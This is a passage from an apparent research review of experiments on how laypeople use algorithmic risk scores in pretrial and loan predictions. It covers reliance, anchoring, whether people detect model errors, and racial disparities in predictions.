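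Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, try to calculate this. They imagine an ideal decision-maker who sees the case, the person's own answer and the model's answer, and always picks the answer with the better expected payoff. They then compare four results, illustrated here with invented numbers:

| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The person alone or the model alone, whichever is better | 70% |
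| The ideal decision-maker | 80% |
| An ideal decision-maker who must accept the model's answer as often as real participants do | 78% |
| Real participants with the model's advice | 66% |

The drop from 80% to 78% is the reliance loss, which comes from following the model too often or too rarely. The further drop to 66% is the discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues divide both by the 10 points that ideal use of the advice could add, which gives a reliance loss of 0.2 and a discrimination loss of 1.2.

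They applied this to data from three published experiments. In one, people answered questions from the law school admission test with a model's help. These participants followed the model more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, but this accounted for little of their loss, most of which came from following it on the wrong questions. In the experiment by Fogliato and colleagues on rearrest, participants who made a prediction before seeing the model's had a smaller reliance loss than those who saw it immediately, but a slightly larger discrimination loss.

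In principle, discrimination loss leaves out bad luck, since even the ideal decision-maker can't foresee it. But when almost every case is unique, researchers can't observe how often identical cases turn out badly. In their main estimates, Guo and colleagues therefore assume that the ideal decision-maker knows the actual outcomes, so some bad luck counts as detectable error. Their conclusions held when they repeated the analysis with similar cases grouped together, which avoids this problem.

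### What repeated exposure does to the estimates

All these measures average over many cases, which can hide changes in how a participant uses the scores over time. Participants may come to trust the scores more, start ignoring them, or learn when to use them. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, more than half of them in medicine, and found that only 51 dealt with such changes.

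They define four effects that a trial could estimate. Suppose that participants' average Brier scores on their 25th case depend on which cases came with a risk score, again with invented numbers:

| Cases with a risk score | Average Brier score on case 25 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.76 |
| Case 25 only | 0.79 |
| All 25 | 0.77 |
| Cases 1 to 24 | 0.75 |

The immediate effect of seeing a risk score for the first time is a gain of 0.03. The habituation effect, the difference between being used to the scores and seeing one for the first time, is a loss of 0.02. These two effects add up to the global effect, a gain of 0.01. The skilling effect is a loss of 0.01, because people who have come to depend on the scores do worse without them than people who never had them.

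Green and Chen assigned each participant to see scores always or never, so they could estimate the global effect but could not separate it into its parts. Trials that decide at random for each case whether to show a score have a bigger problem, because seeing scores on some cases can affect decisions on others. Wang and Baiocchi prove that this biases the usual estimate of the global effect if outcomes steadily improve or worsen as a person sees more scores.

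Wang and Baiocchi recommend that some participants always see scores, some never do, and the rest start or stop seeing them at different points. This makes estimates less precise because it splits participants among many schedules. An experiment with 25 cases would need 50 schedules, so a sample the size of Green and Chen's, with 554 participants, would have about 11 per schedule.

Experiments that ask for a prediction before every score have a related problem. By the 30th case, a participant making an "unaided" prediction has already seen 29 scores. If the participant has learned to imitate the model, their predictions will differ less often, and the cases where they still differ may be unusual. Influence and relative self-reliance could then change during a session even if the participant is no better or worse at judging the advice. It isn't clear how much this matters in practice. Wang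 and Baiocchi report that an earlier analysis of a judge's decisions at real pretrial hearings found no sign that scores in some cases affected decisions in later ones, but the test may have been too weak to detect an effect.

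## Can laypeople tell when a risk prediction is wrong?

Two experiments by Green and Chen are the main evidence on this question. In both, participants who saw a model's risk scores generally predicted better than participants who did not, but worse than the model alone. Their opinions of the model's accuracy were also not usefully related to how accurate it had been. Green and Chen conclude that people cannot reliably evaluate a risk assessment. The finding that people make the model's predictions worse is solid, but the finding about their opinions is weaker than it looks because most of the errors they were supposed to notice came from luck.

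### Accuracy with and without the score

In the first experiment, 250 participants saw only the profiles, and 304 also saw the risk score. The false positive rates below use a threshold of 50%.

| | Average Brier score | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Participants with profiles only | 0.756 | 17.7% |
| Participants with profiles and risk scores | 0.786 | 14.8% |
| Model alone | 0.807 | 10.1% |

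Seeing the model's risk score closed 59% of the gap in Brier score between unaided participants and the model. Participants could have closed the whole gap by copying the risk score every time. Even answering 30% every time would have earned them a slightly better Brier score, about 0.79.

Participants gave a different number from the score in 59% of their predictions, going higher in 27% and lower in 32%. Their whole shortfall relative to the model came from these predictions, which did about 0.035 worse than the model's on average.

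Green and Chen found no strategy for using the scores that beat the model. In a survey at the end of the experiment, 156 participants described how they had used the scores. The ten who said they had copied them averaged 0.81, and the nine who said they had ignored them averaged 0.77. The rest had combined the score with their own judgment. Those who started from the score and those who started from their own view both averaged 0.79.

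Of the participants who saw the scores, 23.7% performed better on average than the model on their 25 cases, 12.2% performed equally well and 64.1% performed worse. A calculation that Green and Chen do not make suggests that the 23.7% had no particular talent for spotting errors.

Suppose that participants departed from sound scores blindly. Moving a sound score *s* by *d* costs *d*² on average, but in any one case the outcome *y* (1 or 0) also adds 2*d*(*y* − *s*), which may be a gain or a loss. The observed loss of 0.021 per prediction implies an average *d*² of 0.021, and the model's Brier score implies an average *s*(1 − *s*) of 0.193. Over 25 cases, the gap between participant and model then has a standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) of

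√(4 × 0.021 × 0.193 / 25) ≈ 0.025

The expected loss is about 0.8 standard deviations, so roughly 20% of these blind participants would beat the model by luck. Those who made smaller changes than average would have an even better chance. The observed 23.7% is therefore about what we would expect if nobody could detect errors.

### Confidence and ratings of the model

Green and Chen also asked participants to rate, from 1 to 5, their confidence in their own predictions, the model's accuracy and its influence on them. Average confidence was 3.2. More confident participants tended to make worse predictions, whether or not they had seen the model's risk scores.

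Green and Chen compared participants' ratings of the model's accuracy with its average Brier score on the 25 cases each participant had seen. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 0.91, but participants who had seen the model do well did not rate it more highly than those who had seen it do badly. Participants seem to have had a better, if rough, sense of how much the model influenced them, since those who reported more influence had followed its scores more closely.

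### The second experiment

In March 2019, Green and Chen ran a larger experiment to test whether presenting the score differently would help. They recruited 1,156 participants to assess defendants and 732 to assess loan applicants. Each participant judged 40 cases, drawn from a set of 300, and the bonus worked as before.

The pretrial model used the same data and five facts as before and had an AUC of about 0.66. The loan model had an AUC of about 0.71. Green and Chen developed it from 206,913 Lending Club loans issued in 2015, about a quarter of which ended in default. It used the same seven facts that appeared in the loan profiles: the applicant's income, credit score and home ownership, and the loan's size, interest rate, length and monthly payment.

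Green and Chen randomly assigned participants to one of six conditions:

- Baseline: participants saw only the profile.
- RA Prediction: they saw the profile and the risk score.
- Default: they saw both, and the answer form started at the risk score, which they could change.
- Update: they made a prediction from the profile, then saw the score and predicted again.
- Explanation: they saw the score and a list of the facts that had notably raised or lowered it.
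- Feedback: they saw the score and, after each prediction, learned the actual outcome.

The table gives the average Brier scores for the two simplest conditions and the model. The last row is calculated from the share of cases with a bad outcome (32.3% for defendants and 26.0% for loans).

| | Pretrial | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| RA Prediction | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| Model alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |
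| Answering 30% every time | 0.781 | 0.806 |

The results match those of the first experiment, including the unfavorable comparison with a constant answer. Average scores in the Default, Update and Explanation conditions also fell between those of Baseline and the model in both settings. Only Feedback did not reliably improve scores over Baseline.

Green and Chen then ran three tests in each of the five conditions that included a score. The first was whether more confident participants predicted better. The second was whether participants rated the model higher when it had done better on their cases. The third was whether the score influenced predictions more when the score was closer to the outcome. In the table, "positive" means that participants showed the desired ability, "negative" means the opposite, and "none" means no statistically significant link.

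| Condition and setting | Confidence and own performance | Rating and accuracy of the model | Reliance and accuracy of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| RA Prediction, pretrial | None | None | Negative |
| RA Prediction, loans | None | None | None |
| Default, pretrial | None | None | None |
| Default, loans | Negative | Negative | None |
| Update, pretrial | None | Negative | None |
| Update, loans | Negative | Negative | None |
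| Explanation, pretrial | None | None | Negative |
| Explanation, loans | None | None | Positive |
| Feedback, pretrial | None | None | Negative |
| Feedback, loans | None | None | None |

Participants did not judge the model's accuracy correctly in any of the ten combinations. Their reliance on the score rose with its accuracy in one combination, fell in three and showed no link in six. The one positive result, with a *p*-value of 0.006, is weaker evidence than it looks, because if there were no real links, ten independent tests would still have about a 6% chance of producing at least one result that strong.

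The results on confidence are weaker than in the first experiment. Higher confidence was associated with worse performance in only two combinations, both involving loans. It was not significantly associated with performance in the pretrial RA Prediction condition, which closely repeats the first experiment. It is therefore safer to conclude that confidence is a poor guide to performance than that confident people generally perform worse.

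Some participants said they relied on the score only when they felt unsure about a case. This is a good strategy if people feel unsure about the cases they are likely to get wrong. Green and Chen asked about confidence only once, at the end, so their data do not show whether participants felt less sure about the cases they got wrong.

### How much of the variation was luck

Everyone in the first experiment received scores from the same model, so its measured accuracy differed between participants only because they saw different defendants. Green and Chen do not calculate how much it would differ by chance, but this is easy to estimate.

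A sound risk score of 30% gets a Brier score of either 0.91 or 0.51, depending on the outcome. The standard deviation is 0.4 × √(0.3 × 0.7), or 0.183. For an average of 25 such cases, it is 0.183 / √25, or 0.037.

Among 304 participants, the luckiest and unluckiest would typically fall about 2.9 standard deviations from the model's overall average of 0.807, a range of roughly 0.70 to 0.91. The observed range was 0.69 to 0.91, so luck alone can account for nearly all of it.

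The same calculation for every score the model produced gives the following, assuming the model is well calibrated:

| Risk score | Expected Brier score | Standard deviation of a 25-case average |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.91 | 0.048 |
| 20% | 0.84 | 0.048 |
| 30% | 0.79 | 0.037 |
| 40% | 0.76 | 0.020 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.76 | 0.020 |

Participants could have foreseen a small part of the variation in the model's measured accuracy, because a person who happens to get many low scores can expect the model to do well. If half of the model's scores were 20% and half were 40%, differences in the mix of cases would make its measured accuracy vary with a standard deviation of 0.008, compared with 0.037 from luck. Even someone who knew every defendant's true risk could have foreseen only about 5% of the total variation. Ordinary participants, rating the model on a five-point scale, had little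 chance of showing any link between their ratings and its accuracy.

Luck explains the results on confidence less well. It also affected participants' averages, which would tend to hide a link between confidence and skill, but it would not normally create a negative link like the one in the first experiment.

### Why following good predictions can mean following low scores

The expected Brier scores in the table also complicate the test of reliance. A well-calibrated forecast *p* has an expected score of 1 − *p*(1 − *p*), so low forecasts do better on average than middling ones. A participant who follows low forecasts closely and resists middling ones will therefore seem to rely more on the model when it is accurate, even if they can't detect its errors.

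Conversely, someone who thinks that defendants are riskier than the model suggests will resist its low scores, and will seem to rely on it least when it is most accurate. One participant in the first experiment paid the scores little attention because "I felt the percentages were too low." Many others in that experiment probably agreed. When unaided participants' average prediction for a defendant was above the score, the gap averaged 25 percentage points, compared with 11 when it was below.

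This could explain some of the negative results for reliance, and perhaps for the ratings. To separate error detection from a dislike of low scores, researchers would have to compare cases with the same score, such as defendants scored at 30% who did and did not violate the terms of release. But if the model is sound, participants could tell those defendants apart only by luck, unless they had relevant information that the model didn't use.

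### What participants could have noticed

Green and Chen's participants had only two facts that the model lacked, the defendant's race and gender. Gender may have helped them correct the first experiment's scores a little, but race could hardly have helped, because that experiment's model was well calibrated for both Black and white defendants.

Participants could still have improved on the model if it had used its facts badly. That is possible for a few unusual profiles, but the pretrial model was fitted to data on nearly 38,000 defendants, and a person reading profiles for 20 minutes is unlikely to judge better how its five facts relate to the outcome. Most of the scores were probably about as good as the profiles allowed.

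Neither experiment included deliberately faulty scores, such as scores based on mistyped records, so the results don't show whether participants were unable to spot faults or had almost none to spot. A stronger test would give some participants a good model and others a bad one, then compare the two groups' ratings and reliance.

### Why the results still matter for oversight

Even if there was little to correct, participants did not act as if they knew this. A good overseer with no more information than the model would leave most of its scores alone, but these participants changed more than half of them and made the predictions worse. Evaluating advice includes recognising when one has nothing to add, and there is strong evidence that they failed to do this.

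Green and Chen also point out that rules on human oversight assume an ability their participants lacked, citing the Loomis ruling as an example. Human oversight fails as a safeguard if nobody can tell that a score is wrong, but the remedy depends on why they can't tell. Training might help people who overlook visible faults, but if the file contains no sign of the fault, they need information that the model lacks.

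The Feedback condition gives another reason to doubt the argument from luck. Participants couldn't have foreseen luck, but in this condition they learned what happened in all 40 cases, so they had the information to judge how well the model had done. Their ratings still were not significantly related to its accuracy in either setting.

This was a fairly hard test, however. If all 40 scores were 30%, a participant would expect to see 12 violations, with a standard deviation of about 3. A participant who saw the model do noticeably badly might have seen 15 violations instead, and would have had to remember this when filling in the survey. The groups were also fairly small, with 210 participants in the pretrial setting and 113 in the loan setting. The result is evidence against people being able to judge a model's accuracy from experience, but the study could have missed a moderate ability.

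### Correcting large and small errors

In a later experiment, Sele and Chugunova (2024, *Putting a human in the loop*) tested directly whether people intervene in the right cases. They asked 292 people in Switzerland, most of them students, to predict how American high school students had ranked in a national mathematics test. Ranks were in percentiles, so a student at the 60th percentile did better than 60% of those tested. Participants saw a profile of each student with nine facts, such as favourite subject and family background.

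Participants received a recommended answer for each of 20 students. They could choose whether it came from a statistical model or another person, but the two recommendations never differed by more than two percentiles. The researchers told participants that both sources were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average. They randomly assigned 108 participants to a group that had to accept the recommendation and 184 to a group that could change it. Participants could earn up to 15 Swiss francs for an accurate prediction and did not learn the students' real results during the task.

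Participants who could change the recommendation did so 63% of the time. Their final answers were off by 18.0 percentiles on average, compared with 17.4 for the group that had to accept it, a small but statistically significant difference. The group that could change the recommendation was still more confident in its answers, with an average rating of 48 out of 100 against 41.

Sele and Chugunova then compared large errors with small ones. They counted a recommendation as a large error if it was at least 26 percentiles from the student's real rank, as a quarter of them were. Participants changed 60% of these recommendations and 64% of the others. Their changes averaged 9.6 percentiles for large errors and 11.3 for small ones. Sele and Chugunova conclude that human monitors fail to act as an emergency brake.

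People clearly did not concentrate on the large errors, but it is much less certain that they actively avoided them. All participants saw the same 20 students, so the large errors come from only about five profiles, and some quirk of those five could produce a difference of four percentage points. For example, participants were less likely to change very high or very low recommendations, whether or not these were right. They also had the same facts as the model, so a large error often just meant that a student had done surprisingly well or badly.

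The experiment adds to Green and Chen's results by testing a different kind of prediction, with no defendants or borrowers. Participants' changes still made a model's answers worse on average. Yet when they were asked how often a person should monitor algorithms that make important decisions, their average answer was 75 on a scale from 0 (never) to 100 (always).

### Tasks in which people catch some errors

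Laypeople can detect a model's errors in some tasks. Gagan Bansal and colleagues ran an experiment with questions from the law school admission test and a model about as accurate as their participants. Guo and colleagues reanalyzed the experiment and confirmed that participants with the model's advice were more accurate than either the participants or the model alone, which they could not have achieved without telling right advice from wrong.

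In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) reanalysed more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, including the rearrest predictions that Fogliato and colleagues collected from laypeople. The other tasks ranged from spotting fake videos to diagnosing skin cancer, and some of the participants were doctors. When participants' own answers differed from the model's, they switched to the model's answer 34% of the time if it was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong.

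People therefore had some ability to detect errors. This ability can be measured as an AUC, which here is the chance that a person finds a random piece of correct advice more credible than a random piece of wrong advice. Under the standard assumptions of signal detection theory, which Berger and colleagues also use, the two rates imply an AUC of about 0.62, only slightly better than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

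It was also too little to make up for people's reluctance to switch. The model disagreed with the person in about 34 of every 100 cases, and was right in about 21 of those and wrong in about 13. The table uses the average rates to show roughly how many of the 34 disagreements would end in a correct answer under three policies.

| What the person does in a disagreement | Correct answers out of 34 |
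|---|---|
| Always keeps their own answer | 13 |
| Switches as often as real participants did | 18 |
| Always switches to the model's answer | 21 |

The advice helped people, but they would have done better by always accepting it. This agrees with Green and Chen's results on accuracy, although the tasks were very different and some participants were experts. It also shows that people can detect some errors.

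Berger and colleagues found that people's ability to tell right advice from wrong varied starkly between datasets, so these averages can't be taken as an estimate for rearrest. Much probably depends on whether a person can check the answer. People who doubt the model's answer to a law school question can work through the argument again. They can also read a book review and see whether the reviewer liked the book, and on that task unaided people were right 88% of the time, compared with 84% for the model.

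Fake hotel reviews are harder to check. In an experiment by Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan, unaided people identified them correctly 51% of the time, while the model was right 87% of the time. Guo and colleagues calculate that adding the participants' own answers to the model's would have helped even an ideal decision-maker very little. Rearrest predictions are similarly hard to check because a participant who doubts a risk score can reread the profile but can't look up whether the defendant will be rearrested.

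## How strongly do risk scores sway people's predictions?

Estimates of how much a risk score sways people's predictions vary widely. In Green and Chen's first experiment, predictions moved on average about three fifths of the way to the score (an influence of 0.61). In *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance* (Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi, 2019), participants changed only 7.6% of their answers after seeing a model's advice. Much of this difference comes from the kind of answer the researchers asked for and how they calculated the effect.

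### An experiment in which few answers changed

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues recruited 103 people in the United States through Prolific, a platform similar to Mechanical Turk. Each participant assessed the same 50 defendants, drawn at random from the 1,000 Broward County cases that Dressel and Farid had used. For each defendant, participants read a short profile, answered yes or no to whether the defendant would commit a crime within two years, and rated their confidence. They then saw a computer program's prediction that the defendant "will" or "will not" do so, were told that the program was right about 68% of defendants, and answered again. Participants were paid £2 regardless of accuracy. Two follow-up studies added outcome feedback and financial incentives.

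Participants changed 390 of their 5,150 answers, 340 to match the program's answer and 50 to depart from it. Their accuracy rose from 60.2% to 61.6%, still well below the program's 68%. This small gain implies that about 230 of the changes corrected a mistake and about 160 introduced one.

The 7.6% figure understates the advice's influence, because participants already agreed with the program 72% of the time. In the 1,458 cases where they disagreed, they switched to the program's answer 23% of the time. Overall agreement rose only to 77%.

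Two thirds of the changes (260 of 390) were toward predicting no new crime, probably because the program was the more lenient one in most disagreements. Participants initially predicted reoffending in 48% of cases and the program in only 32%. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues had expected more changes toward leniency because criminal law presumes innocence, and they conclude that advice to predict no reoffending has the stronger effect. But participants who disagreed with the program switched about 22% of the time when it predicted no new crime and about 28% of the time when it predicted one.

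### Which of the program's errors people accepted

The program was wrong about 16 of the 50 defendants. It missed 12 who reoffended and wrongly predicted that four others would. The next table shows how often participants' final answers matched the program's, calculated from the published regression estimates.

| Program's prediction | Cases | Final answers that matched it |
|---|---|---|
| No new crime, right | 22 | 72.5% |
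| No new crime, wrong | 12 | 74.4% |
| New crime, right | 12 | 89.8% |
| New crime, wrong | 4 | 75.0% |

The average participant therefore accepted about 12 of the 16 errors, nine of which were missed reoffenders. Participants accepted the program's lenient predictions about as often when they were wrong as when they were right, so they showed no ability to tell which of these defendants would reoffend. They seemed to resist false alarms somewhat, but this result is based on only four defendants. The apparent effect of the true outcome was no longer statistically significant once Grgić-Hlača and colleagues controlled for other differences between cases.

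Most of this acceptance reflected what participants already thought. Across all 34 defendants who the program predicted would not reoffend, participants predicted no new crime 67% of the time before seeing the advice and 73% afterwards. Like Dressel and Farid's crowd, they made many of the same mistakes as the algorithm.

### Real scores and altered scores

Two experiments with COMPAS scores by the same researcher seem to contradict each other. In one, reported in *Algorithms in Human Decision-Making* (Vaccaro, 2019), 75 Mechanical Turk workers saw only profiles of 40 Broward County defendants, and another 75 also saw the defendants' real COMPAS scores. The first group predicted reoffending with 54.2% accuracy and the second with 51.0%, but the difference was not statistically significant. COMPAS itself was 65% accurate.

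In the other experiment, participants saw altered scores for the same 40 defendants. One group saw each score lowered by three points and another saw it raised by three, within a scale from 0 to 10. Participants then gave their own risk scores, which averaged 3.88 in the group with lowered scores and 5.96 in the group with raised scores. These averages differ by about two points, while the scores shown to the two groups differed by at most six points for any defendant, so participants' answers differed by at least a third as much as the scores they saw.

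These results are compatible, because accuracy can stay the same while many answers change, provided the changes reduce accuracy about as much as they improve it. Vaccaro found that the real scores altered how fair participants' predictions were to Black and white defendants, so they must have had some effect. The altered scores also made an effect easier to detect, because they differed by up to six points between two groups, while real scores are often close to what people already think.

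The altered scores are closer to planted errors than anything in Green and Chen's experiments, and participants clearly took them into account. But to measure whether people detect errors, we would also need to know whether they followed unaltered scores more closely. A score of 4 on the COMPAS scale also has no obvious meaning to a layperson, so some participants may have used the scores to learn how the scale worked, without changing their minds about how dangerous anyone was.

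### Whether the score acts as an anchor

Vaccaro attributes the effect of the altered scores to anchoring, in which a number people see before making a judgment pulls their judgment toward it. In one demonstration, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had people spin a rigged wheel and then estimate what percentage of African nations belonged to the United Nations. People whose wheel stopped at 10 guessed 25% on average, while those whose wheel stopped at 65 guessed 45%. The number on the wheel was unrelated to the question, so merely seeing it must have affected the guesses.

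A risk score carries information, so someone who moves their prediction toward it may be taking good advice. To separate anchoring from advice-taking, researchers have to show everyone the same kind of score and vary when they see it. Fogliato and colleagues did this with 531 Mechanical Turk workers, each of whom assessed 40 people sentenced in Pennsylvania. Participants estimated the chance that each person was rearrested within three years and also gave a yes-or-no prediction.

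Fogliato and colleagues first showed participants 14 profiles without a risk score and told them the outcome after each answer. For the next 25 profiles, participants saw a model's risk score but did not learn the outcomes. The researchers randomly assigned 260 participants to see the score together with the profile, and 271 to answer first, then see the score and answer again. For the last profile, everyone saw the score together with the profile.

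If the score acted as an anchor, people who saw it immediately should have ended up closer to it. They ended up further away:

| | Average distance from the score |
|---|---|
| Answered first, before seeing the score | 18.8 points |
| Answered first, after seeing the score | 13.3 points |
| Saw the score immediately | 16.1 points |

The yes-or-no answers differed from the model's in 34.6% of cases in both groups, and accuracy was almost identical. Other researchers have since reanalysed these data to study the order of advice.

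Fogliato and colleagues suggest that participants who saw the score immediately may have wanted to show that they were doing more than copying it, while those who had already given their own answer had less need to. A second question asked just after a score appears may also look like an invitation to revise. Either way, this experiment doesn't support the idea that committing to an answer first makes people resist the score. The finding concerns only timing, so a very wrong score could still mislead people, as Vaccaro's altered scores seem to have done.

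Haste doesn't seem to explain the lack of an anchoring effect. Participants spent an average of only 15 seconds on an assessment, and revised answers took an average of 9.4 seconds, but Fogliato and colleagues still found no anchoring when they left out answers given in under 3, 5 or 10 seconds. Participants also took breaks and spent about a fifth of their time on four of the 40 profiles, so session length is a poor measure of how carefully they considered each one. Those who rushed through the whole survey did badly, but otherwise there was little sign that more time meant better predictions.

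People are only partly aware of how much a score affects them. Vaccaro's participants noticed its influence only some of the time. In Fogliato's experiment, participants who answered before seeing the score said they had revised 59% of their risk estimates because of it, compared with 36% among those who saw it immediately. The two groups differed much less in how close their estimates actually were to the score. Writing down an answer first may make people more aware of the score's influence.

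### Yes-or-no answers and percentages

Whether participants give a probability or a yes-or-no answer explains much of the contrast between 0.61 and 7.6%. Suppose a participant thinks a defendant has an 80% chance of reoffending and then sees a score of 40%. With an influence of 0.37, the participant's estimate falls substantially, to about 65%, but their yes-or-no answer is still yes. The estimate would drop below 50% only if the influence were greater than 0.75.

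Fogliato and colleagues asked for both risk estimates and yes-or-no answers, so their experiment shows how the model affected each for the same people and cases. Among participants who answered first, the average influence on risk estimates was 0.37. These participants changed only 10.2% of their yes-or-no answers, and their agreement with the model rose from 61.7% to 65.4%. When they had disagreed with the model, they switched to its answer about 18% of the time, compared with 23% in Grgić-Hlača's experiment, so the two experiments give similar results on comparable measures.

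People's yes-or-no answers also don't always match their probability estimates. Participants predicted a rearrest in 26% of the cases where they had put the chance below 50%, and in 44% of those where they had put it between 40% and 49%. Only about a third of participants always answered yes when their estimate was above 50% and no when it was below. The others lost money on average by not following this rule, because part of the bonus depended on the accuracy of their yes-or-no answers. Fogliato and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including trouble with probabilities, carelessness and a feeling that missing a future offender is worse than a false alarm.

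This loose connection makes yes-or-no answers a noisy measure of influence. In Fogliato's experiment, nearly a third of the changes went against the answer implied by the model's score (rearrest if above 50%, no rearrest if below), compared with 13% in Grgić-Hlača's. Fogliato and colleagues think this is because their participants saw only a percentage, whereas Grgić-Hlača's saw a plain "will" or "will not". Someone who sees a score of 45% and predicts a rearrest may not think they are rejecting the advice.

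Yes-or-no answers also don't show changes in confidence. In Grgić-Hlača's experiment, participants' final confidence was about one point higher on a seven-point scale when the advice matched their first answer than when it didn't. Similarly, an unsure judge might become sure after seeing a score that agrees with their initial view, but the recorded decision would be the same.

### How far the score was from people's own view

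Green and Chen's figure of 0.61 is higher than Fogliato and colleagues' 0.37, and the type of answer can't explain the difference because both figures describe percentage estimates. People may move further when the score surprises them. Green and Chen found that influence grew with the gap between the score and the control group's average. Fogliato and colleagues found a weak relationship of this kind when the score was below the participant's first estimate and none when it was above.

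But the gaps themselves were similar in size in the two experiments, as the next table shows. Green and Chen's figures compare group averages, and Fogliato's compare each participant's two answers.

| | Average gap | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| Score lower than people's own view, Green and Chen | 25 points | 14 points |
| Score lower than people's own view, Fogliato | 22 points | 8 points |
| Score higher than people's own view, Green and Chen | 11 points | 6 to 8 points |
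| Score higher than people's own view, Fogliato | 14 points | 7 points |

When the score was higher than their own estimate, people in both experiments raised the estimate by about 7 points. The main difference is that Green and Chen's participants lowered their estimates much more when the score was lower. The size of the gap between score and estimate can't explain that difference.

### The same person or different groups

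A better explanation is that the two measures count different things. Someone who sees many risk scores learns about the defendants in general as well as about each one. If most scores are between 10% and 50%, for example, a participant who had been answering 60% or 70% will soon realise that those answers are too high. Green and Chen's control group never saw a score, so they couldn't learn this way. Their measure therefore includes both this general learning and the effect of each score on the prediction for that defendant.

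Fogliato's measure misses most of the general lesson that participants learn from the scores, because after a few cases that lesson has already changed their first answers. His participants also had less to learn from the scores, because they knew from the instructions that 42% of offenders were rearrested and had practised on 14 cases with feedback.

The Update condition in Green and Chen's second experiment shows how large this general lesson can be. Even the predictions that its participants made before seeing each score were better than those of the Baseline group, which never saw scores:

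| Average Brier score | Pretrial | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| Update, first prediction | 0.772 | 0.799 |
| Update, final prediction | 0.782 | 0.813 |

Participants' first predictions, made before they saw the score for the case, accounted for about 70% of the total improvement in the pretrial setting and 75% in the loan setting. Some of this improvement may have come from taking more care, but Green and Chen attribute it to participants learning from the scores on earlier cases. First predictions improved over the 40 pretrial cases, and in the loan setting they improved sharply after the first case.

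*Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* also measured influence within the same person, and it too reported a fairly low figure. When the score was higher than the participant's first estimate, its influence was 0.35 for Black defendants and significantly lower for white defendants.

The group comparison is also less stable than a single figure of 0.61 suggests. For scores above people's own view, Green and Chen's first experiment found an average influence of 0.68 for Black defendants and 0.54 for white defendants. When they showed scores in the same way in their second experiment, the figures were 0.50 and 0.12. When the score is close to the control group's average, small errors change the result a lot. If the gap is 10 points, an error of 3 points in the average of the group that saw the score changes the calculated influence by 0.3. The difference between 0.61 and 0.37 therefore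 comes partly from measuring different things and partly from the normal variation between similar experiments.

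## Do people use risk scores differently for Black and white defendants?

If people respond to the same risk score differently depending on a defendant's race, a fair score can lead to unfair predictions. Green and Chen call such responses "disparate interactions". Before their first experiment, they predicted that participants using the scores would tend to raise risk predictions for Black defendants and lower them for white defendants. They found this pattern in both of their experiments, but the differences were small, and defendants' criminal records may explain much of the pattern.

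### Influence by race and deviation by race

One measure compares the score's influence on predictions for Black and white defendants. Suppose the control group predicts an average risk of 30% each for a Black and a white defendant, and the model gives both a score of 40%. If participants who see the score predict 36.8% on average for the Black defendant and 35.4% for the white defendant, its influence is 6.8/10, or 0.68, for the Black defendant and 5.4/10, or 0.54, for the white defendant. Green and Chen calculate influence separately for scores above and below the control group's average, because higher scores pull predictions up and lower scores pull them down.

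The other measure uses deviations, meaning the participant's prediction minus the score. If participants predict 32.4% on average for Black defendants with a score of 30% and 29.8% for white defendants with the same score, the average deviations are +2.4 and −0.2 points. The gap between the two groups is therefore 2.6 points wider in participants' average predictions than in the average scores.

The influences and deviations in these examples are the averages from the first experiment:

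| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Influence of scores above the control group's average | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Average increase those scores caused | 7.5 points | 6.3 points |
| Predictions above the score | 30.0% | 22.0% |
| Predictions equal to the score | 40.8% | 40.8% |
| Predictions below the score | 29.2% | 37.2% |
| Average deviation | +2.4 points | −0.2 points |

Scores below the control group's average had nearly the same influence for both races (0.61 and 0.60) and lowered predictions by 14 points for each.

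The difference in upward influence was statistically significant (*p* = 0.02) but amounted to only about one percentage point in the predictions. The difference in the average increase per defendant was not significant (*p* = 0.076). When Green and Chen analysed every prediction separately, they got a *p*-value of 0.003, but this analysis treats predictions about the same defendant as independent. If something unusual in one profile leads people to raise their predictions, it will affect all the predictions about that defendant.

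The difference in deviations has a *p*-value below one in a trillion, but it comes from the same kind of calculation. Green and Chen also ran a stricter analysis that allowed for differences between individual defendants and participants. When that analysis included the score and the facts in the profile, race no longer predicted deviations. Participants tended to go above the score for defendants who were younger, had more arrests or convictions, had missed a court date before or faced a violent charge. After a similar adjustment, race still predicted how strongly higher scores influenced participants, so the evidence for a direct effect of race comes from the influence measure.

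### Counting a criminal record twice

Green and Chen attribute the deviations to double counting. Suppose a defendant's prior convictions raise his score from 30% to 50%. A participant who sees the 50% and answers 60% because of the convictions has counted them again, since the score already includes them.

Someone who double counted prior convictions and missed court dates for every defendant would still widen the gap between the groups. In the first experiment, 40.9% of the Black defendants and 26.9% of the white defendants had a prior conviction, and 33.0% and 19.3% had previously missed a court date. Adding ten points for each of these two facts would raise the average prediction by 7.4 points for Black defendants and 4.6 points for white defendants. The difference of 2.8 points is close to the 2.6 that Green and Chen observed. This calculation leaves out that real participants also lowered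 many predictions, but double counting could produce a gap of this size without anyone considering race.

The results also fit a simpler explanation, that people give a criminal record more weight than the model does. A participant who averages their own estimate of 70% with a score of 50% will also answer 60%, without counting anything twice. Telling people that the score already includes prior convictions should reduce double counting, but it won't help much if they simply overestimate how strongly convictions are linked to risk.

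### The second experiment

In their second experiment, Green and Chen could compare races only for defendants, because the loan records did not include race. In all five conditions with a score, higher scores had more influence on predictions about Black defendants than about white defendants, and the difference was statistically significant in three of them. With the plain score, the influence was 0.50 for Black defendants and 0.12 for white defendants (*p* = 0.001), a gap of 0.38. The gap was also 0.38 when participants received outcome feedback, but only 0.07 when they made their own prediction first.

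In every condition, participants' predictions were again above the score on average for Black defendants and below it for white defendants. With the plain score, the difference between the two groups was 2.3 points, close to the 2.6 points in the first experiment.

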